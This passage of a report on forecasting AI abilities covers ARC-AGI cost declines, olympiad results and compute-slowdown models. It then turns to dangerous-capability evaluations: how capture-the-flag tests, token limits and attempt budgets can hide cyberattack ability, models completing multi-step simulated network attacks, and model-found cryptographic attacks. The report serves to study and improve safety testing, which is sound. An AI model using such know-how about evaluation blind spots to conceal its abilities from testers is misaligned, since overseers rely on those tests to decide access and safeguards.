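*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and *k*, *α* and *C* are numbers that the researchers fit to their results. The last step gives the loss at which a future model should gain the ability without fine-tuning. The usual scaling curve for loss then converts this into training compute.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks by making predictions from models with 3 billion parameters and checking them against models with 7 and 13 billion. How far ahead they could see depended on the task:

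| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times | About 13 months |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | About 12 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | About 7 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times | Under 6 months |

Even in school mathematics, one prediction from a shorter distance narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues compared their horizon with OpenAI's success in predicting some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's problem was easier because the smaller models could already do the tasks to some extent.

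They also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to succeed on a hard programming test at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The existing models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, almost never succeeded. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta had not trained a larger model on the same data. A model with a different design or better training data might gain the ability at a much smaller size.

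If no model can do a task, a forecaster can fine-tune a few of them before concluding that an essential idea is missing. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce the ability, it may be only one generation of models away. A failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may not help with tasks that combine many different skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning uncovers abilities that a model already has or speeds up the learning of new ones.

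*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studies scaling without training any new models. It collects the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard tests, and finds that three underlying measures, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, account for about 97 percent of the variation. Within a family, the main measure rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Performance on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve as these measures rise, even if it seems to jump when plotted for a single family with only three or four sizes.

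Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, such as using software tools. Their method combines many model families, so it has far more points on the steep part of the curve than any one developer's models could provide. It still needs some models that have begun to succeed at the task, so fine-tuning is the better test when every model fails completely.

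## Observation of released systems: how quickly costly first successes became cheap

In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 solved three quarters of a set of visual puzzles that earlier language models had almost completely failed, but it cost about five times as much as paying a person. By July 2026 another company's model did better for two cents a puzzle. Unlike the chess matches, this comparison doesn't hold anything constant, because hardware, training and prices all changed. It does show that the ability became cheap within about 19 months.

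### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 as a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that small children already have, such as objects and counting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent.

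GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. At that pace, a language model would have needed another 56 years to reach 75 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, did on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
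|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. So o3 was a slow working prototype mainly because of its price rather than its speed. Using 172 times more compute halved its errors, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. Chollet thought no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4, and he credited o3's new way of searching through possible lines of reasoning. He also advised people to expect that o3's abilities would compete with human work on price "within a fairly short timeline".

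The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for running the six-attempt setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize then switched to the price of a different OpenAI model, which made the estimate ten times higher, and later switched again. By June 2025, its estimate for the six-attempt setting on the private puzzles was $200 per puzzle. That estimate is now $26, although the amount of computing never changed.

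Several later systems approached or passed o3's scores. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* covers the o3 that OpenAI released, a different and weaker model. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* puts the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro at about 1/390 that of o3's more expensive run. The cheapest result is in ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), which covers a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

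| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3 as released | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | About $12 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost fell 1,300-fold from o3's cheaper run to DeepSeek's model in a little over 19 months, or about 86-fold a year. Using the $200 estimate, it fell about 300-fold a year. From o3's more expensive run, it fell 228,000-fold, or roughly 2,000-fold a year.

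The last figure is a misleading measure of progress. OpenAI spent 172 times more to gain 12 points, so any later model that reached 87.5 percent without a thousand attempts per puzzle would have looked like an enormous saving. The fall in cost from the six-attempt run is a better guide, and it is fairly close to the fall of about 77-fold a year implied by Gemini 3 Pro's price. In general, costs will seem to fall faster when the first success was more wasteful.

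Falling from $4,560 to the $5 that a person costs requires a 912-fold drop. A forecaster in 2024 could have used the waiting-time formula to estimate that this would take almost ten years if costs halved every year, or three years if they fell tenfold every year. It took less than 20 months.

### Why the puzzles became cheap

Cheaper hardware explains very little of this. Even if the price of computing had halved every year, it would have fallen only threefold in 19 months, and other changes would still have to account for a factor of more than 400.

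The new models also use far fewer tokens, and each token costs less. At $80 per million tokens, the price that ARC Prize now assumes for o3, two cents would buy 250 tokens, fewer than the 900 squares in one large grid. DeepSeek's model has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion, so it did about 13 times as much arithmetic per token.

Better training contributed a lot. DeepSeek had released an earlier V4 Flash in April 2026 with the same design, size and price. The April version scored 40 points on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, and the July version scored 50 while using 12 percent fewer tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Since the model's size and design stayed the same, most of the gain must have come from training. This is a real-world example of the trade-off Jones measured in Hex, where better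 training replaces thinking time.

Developers also make cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Public scores don't show how much of the fall in cost came from distillation, but they do show how much less smaller models cost. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), the smallest of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 costs about 80 percent less per task than the largest and scores 51 points instead of 59. Chollet and colleagues describe a much smaller model, with 7 million parameters, that scores 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 that scores 20 percent with no training beforehand, taking 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Anyone judging from o3 alone would have greatly overestimated how much computing these puzzles need.

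Some of the fall in cost is only a change in price. *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* (Joos, 2026) mentions an 80 percent price cut by OpenAI, which by itself reduces the cost of using a model to a fifth. DeepSeek discounts text that its computers have recently processed by 98 percent, compared with the usual 90 percent. A company may cut prices because its own costs have fallen or because it wants to attract customers.

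Tuning to the test is the hardest cause to measure. OpenAI trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. In late 2025 ARC Prize gave a version of Gemini 3 puzzles written as lists of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model matched the numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses. Chollet and colleagues concluded that it had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. They believe this also helps models with the private puzzles, because those resemble the public ones, but they could not say how much.

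ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of the earlier tests with simple games. The model gets no instructions and is scored on how efficiently it learns to win. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-5.6 in July 2026 at 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The gap is consistent with part of the earlier progress being specific to grid puzzles, but doesn't prove it, because learning a game by playing is also a different and probably harder task.

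Eight weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run cost about $19,000, while people had cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Much of the improvement came from the software around the model. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, instead of relying on its own notes, its score at the highest effort setting rose from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and the cost fell by a third. OpenAI had found that the same two changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public games. In both comparisons the model and hardware stayed the same, so plotting these scores against compute would have misled a forecaster.

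### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas the school students who compete get two sessions of four and a half hours.

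A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its model had scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. The models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's problems.

The longest time spent on a problem fell at least 16-fold in one year, from up to 72 hours to no more than four and a half. The fall in cost is unknown, because a company can shorten the wait by using more machines, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI published what its runs cost. The problems also change every year, so a higher score doesn't always mean a stronger system.

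The main cause of the 16-fold speed-up was a change of method, since hardware can't account for that much improvement in a year. AlphaProof searched for formal proofs that a computer could check, whereas the 2025 systems were language models with better training in long reasoning. Under the strict scoring rule, AlphaProof was a false alarm, because the ability arrived without a faster AlphaProof. It was still an excellent sign in practice, because anyone who took the three-day solutions as a reason to expect fast ones soon was right within a year.

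Tuning to the test is less of a worry here because the problems are new each July, but the companies did train heavily on mathematics of this kind. Chollet and colleagues count the 2025 medals among several successes on tasks where the models had seen plenty of relevant knowledge in training and somebody could check the answers. They argue that AI can reliably automate such tasks without any new science. If they are right, a costly success on one of these tasks should become cheap fairly soon, and forecasters should be more careful about tasks that lack one or both features.

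### How fast prices fall in general

Both cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to the typical rate. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the lowest price of a model reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. A thousandfold gap would close in about 21 months at the median rate, three years at the slowest, and one year at the fastest.

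*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three colleagues, found that the price of a given level of performance fell more slowly, by about fivefold to tenfold a year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for profit, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. The two studies differ partly because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each level, and its fastest falls came from short, recent periods.

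A forecaster also has to choose which model's price to track. In a chart that Willison discusses, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 costs about $0.028 per task, while several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. If prices fall 50-fold a year, a tenfold difference is about seven months of progress. A forecaster who tracked an average model instead of the cheapest would therefore have dated the point when the ability became affordable roughly seven months too late.

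### Who gets an ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and everybody, including the richest developers, can train a better model on the same budget. The richest developers therefore usually stay ahead and encounter each new ability first, which gives them and their governments some time to study it before it spreads.

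The waiting-time formula also gives the length of that warning when the factor to make up is the gap in budgets. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower that can spend only a hundredth as much on training as the leader reaches the same ability two years later. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, the delay is six and a half years or 14 months. The formula assumes that the follower can use the leader's methods and that its budget stays the same. Secrecy would make the delay longer. Followers can shorten it by spending more or by training on answers from the leader's model.

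We can measure the delay by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on its general index. The olympiad results fit this estimate fairly well. In November 2025, four months after the closed systems' results, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said could solve five of that year's six problems, though the solutions were public by then.

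In 2026 the delay depended strongly on the test. In July the best open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below the best closed model. But on ARC-AGI-2 it scored 60.4 percent, while a closed model had reached 89.2 percent five weeks earlier. The gap was even wider on ARC-AGI-3. Google came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra in six weeks, but the best DeepSeek model that ARC Prize had tested by mid-November scored under 6 percent. On that test, the other leading companies had very little warning, and developers of open models had not yet started to catch up.

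Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument fits o3 well. OpenAI could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a demonstration, and everyone else had at least 11 months before a similar score cost less than a dollar. But the warning was useful only because OpenAI let an outside organisation test the model and publish the result. If a developer doesn't look for an ability, or doesn't disclose it, others may not hear of it until it is cheap.

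### Demonstrations that stayed expensive or stalled

People remember o3 because its ability became cheap. In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. It solved the hardest scrambles about one time in five. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the work, said that robotics lacked the data that other fields had. The hand was a partial prototype, and OpenAI did not turn it into a product even as computing prices fell.

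Whether o3 counts as a success depends on the deadline. Six months after the demonstration, the released o3 scored 15 points lower than the preview. A more expensive version, o3-pro, cost $4.16 a puzzle and did no better. So as of June 2025, the performance in the costly demonstration had not become cheap. Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 also failed about 9 percent of the public puzzles, although people find them easy.

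Published rankings can omit expensive successes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. That rule is sensible for comparing products, but it would exclude o3's $456,000 run, the kind of result a forecaster needs to follow. In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) thought that many, perhaps most, of the tasks AI could potentially automate were still too expensive to automate.

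### If compute grows more slowly

All these rates come from a period when companies were rapidly increasing their spending on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen if those increases stopped. It uses a measure from the research organisation METR called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

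Their model has two parts. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and ideas may get harder to find as efficiency rises. After a while, *A* grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute for experiments. Since both the time horizon and compute have grown at steady exponential rates, it follows that

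growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast and takes 14 months to double. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working month takes a little over seven doublings, so it would take more than eight years instead of just over four.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. As a result, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 in the forecast. The delay is seven years for systems that complete such tasks 80 percent of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

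The model predicts that within one family of models, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation. Ten times more compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line bends slightly at the top, though, and they estimated many of the time horizons from scores on other tests. If the bend is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

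The most debatable assumption is that progress in methods depends on compute and not on the number of researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent. But the model assumes that AI systems won't do the research themselves and speed up progress without more hardware. The forecast slowdown is also still in the future, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

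On the same assumptions, the compute needed for existing abilities would also fall more slowly, since experiments produce the more efficient methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods currently reduce the compute needed for a given time horizon by about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take five and a half years, or eleven if compute grew half as fast.

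## Capability evaluations: cyberattack, codebreaking and biology at large budgets

AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, partly to decide who should have access to the models. Most tests limit how much compute a model can use on each task. A model that fails within the limit may succeed with ten times as many tokens, or with more attempts. In that case, the test has failed to detect a slow working prototype of the dangerous ability.

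The usual test of cyberattack ability is a capture-the-flag challenge, which works like this:

1. The evaluator sets up an isolated computer system with a security weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it.
2. Software around the model lets it run commands on the system and read the results.
3. The evaluator sets a budget in tokens, turns, hours or dollars.
4. The model makes several separate attempts, and the evaluator counts how often it finds the flag.
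5. The developer compares the results on many such challenges with a threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised extra safeguards.

A model that fails a capability evaluation may lack the ability or may only have run out of budget, but a success proves that it can do the task.

### Seven tests with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits matter. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran five tests in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

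The team added compute in three ways. They raised the token limit on the five main tests to between 5 and 30 million per run. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the older parts with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved.

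The table compares each test's usual budget with the larger one. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
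| Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the usual budget was already large and the team raised it by only 37 percent. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, though such a small increase is a poor basis for extrapolation. HealthBench scores really were flat, rising by a third of a point with 625 times as many tokens. The two largest gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models. The FrontierMath test also had only 12 problems, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two problems.

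Performance rose most clearly with budget on the cyber tests. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

Newer models gained the most from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They didn't always need fewer tokens for a given task. Hard tasks usually take many tokens, so a fixed limit hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. Evaluators who keep the same limit for years will understate each generation's ability by more than the last.

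Results also depend on how the budget is divided. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting it among ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget, so a test that gives them many short attempts may also understate their ability.

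Some of these results overstate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On most tests, scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer. Feedback also raised some scores a lot. For example, resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. In other respects the results are conservative, because the team used one simple set-up for every test and didn't tune it to any model.

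### Attacks with many steps

A real attack on a company takes many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this network by an AI model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

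A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be luck, because two versions with the same 45 percent chance of success would differ by at least three successes over ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second exercise, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the 32-step attack.

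AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, and might have concluded that no model could carry one out.

Runs with these large token budgets cost little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and between $1 and $46 with two open-weight models that trailed the best closed ones by several months. If an $85 run succeeds three times in ten, each success costs about $280, probably less than 20 hours of an expert's time. Such an attack costs more than the usual test but probably less than paying an expert, whereas o3's first ARC-AGI results cost more than paying a person.

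Token budgets also change estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI found that the best recent models had a time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double in under three months if the trend were 60 percent steeper.

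A task needs tokens roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. If the token limit were the only obstacle, a budget twenty times larger would have made the horizon about twenty times longer. It became seven times longer, so the longer tasks must also be hard in other ways.

AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track trends. Without it, the best models complete almost every task in the set, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours, so nobody can calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but it makes the result a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

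The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and devices instead. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

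### Why some curves stay flat

Larger budgets don't always help, even in cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by institutes from several countries on two open models, labelled E and F. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Model E solved only about a tenth of the 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. Doubling the limit to 5 million made almost no difference, even though the model had run out of tokens in 81 percent of its failures.

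The run records suggest that more tokens only let Model E repeat itself for longer. In 55 percent of its runs, it at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next, and in 29 percent it gave exactly the same command at least three times in a row. Model F usually gave up well before the limit. To tell whether a budget was too small, evaluators therefore have to check whether the model was still trying new things and getting further when the run ended, not just count how many runs used up the budget.

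Model E was weak by the standards of 2026, and AISI saw the same pattern in older models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint study with Irregular, models released before November 2025 gained much less from large budgets than those released that month. The older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

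The type of task also matters. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared attack challenges from Cybench with a defensive test in which a model searches a company's security records and answers questions about a past attack. They took finished runs with a limit of $2.10 per task and calculated what the scores would have been if each run had stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Failures removed | Defence score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Failures removed |
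|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more reliably than defenders. In a separate run, they doubled DeepSeek's spending limit on the defensive test to $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. They suggest that extra money in an attack pays for more experiments and more chances to recover from a false start, while in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the model has overlooked the important record.

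This explanation is plausible, but the contrast between attack and defence is weaker than it first looks. GPT-5.5 gained more points on defence than on attack. Claude Opus 4.8 gained little on defence partly because it had only nine points left to gain. The share of failures that extra money removed differs much less between attack and defence for these two models than for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek runs also had a limit of 250 messages, and 14 of the 93 runs in the more expensive test reached it, so money may not have been the constraint. The defensive test has only 31 questions, all based on old public data, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 percent on it without seeing any of the records.

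Safeguards can also keep scores flat as the budget grows. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the attack challenges in the same study because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most attempts and scored 9 percent, but scored 87 percent after OpenAI verified the testers' account. The 9 percent score mostly measured the safeguards on that account rather than the model's ability, and a larger budget would not have corrected it.

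Across these studies, scores rise with budget when the model can tell whether a step worked and is capable enough to change its approach if it didn't. Code, mathematics and cyberattack tasks usually provide that feedback. HealthBench conversations don't, and scores on them levelled off within the usual budget. A flat curve is good evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the evaluator has also ruled out refusals, broken test systems and other limits on the run.

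### Forecasts of agent scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (early 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how AI agents would score on Cybench and other tests. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and extended it to future dates. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a test score. They made separate forecasts for a simple set-up and for the best set-ups developers had published.

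The results below come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. LM Market Cap's *Claude Mythos vs Opus* repeats the company's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

| Forecast for the best set-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cybench: 66% in January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89% |
| Cybench: 90% around December 2026 (95% range from April 2026 to April 2029) | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in February 2026 |
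| SWE-bench Verified: 87% in January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 90% around March 2026 (95% range from October 2025 to September 2027) | Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026 |

The software forecast was very accurate. The Cybench forecast was 23 points too low in January, and models passed 90 percent two months before the earliest date in the forecast range. The method's typical error had been about ten points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on older data.

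Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the growing use of inference compute. That could explain why they were wrong about Cybench and right about software. McFadyen and colleagues later found that cyber scores were still climbing at large budgets, while scores on a similar software test had nearly levelled off. But Pimpale and colleagues also noted that by early 2025, developers had put far less work into agents for Cybench than into agents for fixing software, so the best Cybench set-ups in their data may not have been very good.

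The test set-ups also differ. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges. Kassianik and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder variant with a limit of $2.10 per task, and it scored only 76 percent. A forecast of a test score should therefore specify the budget and set-up as well as the date, because otherwise the same forecast can look too cautious to one evaluator and too optimistic to another.

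Pimpale and colleagues also expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, around December 2026. Their 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

### Codebreaking

The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. This method works, and its running time is easy to calculate. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each doubling of computing power lets an attacker break a key only one bit longer in the same time.

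A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second can test every 56-bit key, the length used in an American standard from the 1970s, in less than a tenth of a second. Testing every 128-bit key would take it about 11 trillion years. If the machine's speed doubled every year, it would take about 43 years for that time to fall to one year, and the cipher's designer could cancel this progress by adding 43 bits to the key. Trying every key always works given enough compute, but it is practical only for short keys, so a forecaster has to know the key's length before drawing any conclusion from the method.

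In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new mathematical attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One improves on earlier attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* adds that the HAWK work took the model about 60 hours and that the weakened AES scrambles the data seven times. The full version with a 128-bit key scrambles it ten times.

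According to a news report on Human Progress, the AES attack is 200 to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier one. That speedup on the same hardware is equivalent to eight to ten doublings of computing power. Neither result affected any system in use.

Some of these discoveries are much easier to check than to make. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

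On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much computing it took to find the weaknesses or would take to exploit them.

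Trying every key was a false alarm under the scoring rule for prototypes, because the weaknesses that the companies found in cryptography people rely on didn't come from faster key searches. The July results were a much better sign. They were a partial prototype of AI codebreaking, limited to a scheme not yet in use and a weakened cipher, and less than five months later the companies had found the weaknesses. Evaluators who want early warning should therefore give models days to work on open mathematical problems instead of relying on the price of trying keys.

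### Biology

In biology, the need for laboratory work may limit harm more than the amount of compute available does. A model that attacks a computer can often see within seconds whether an attempt worked. But someone who wants to make a dangerous organism has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate work by hand, and wait days or weeks for many of the results. A correct plan written by a model is therefore at most a partial prototype of the danger.

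If a project needs two months of reading and planning and ten months of laboratory work, a model that did the reading and planning instantly would shorten it from twelve months to ten. Cheaper tokens couldn't shorten it further unless they changed the laboratory work.

Laboratory work slows people down, but a better model can reduce how much of it they need. Suppose each experiment takes a month and succeeds one time in ten, so the average wait for a success is ten months. If a model's advice raises the success rate to one in two, the average wait falls to two months, even though each experiment still takes a month. Computing can also replace some experiments altogether, as AlphaFold 2 did for many protein structures.

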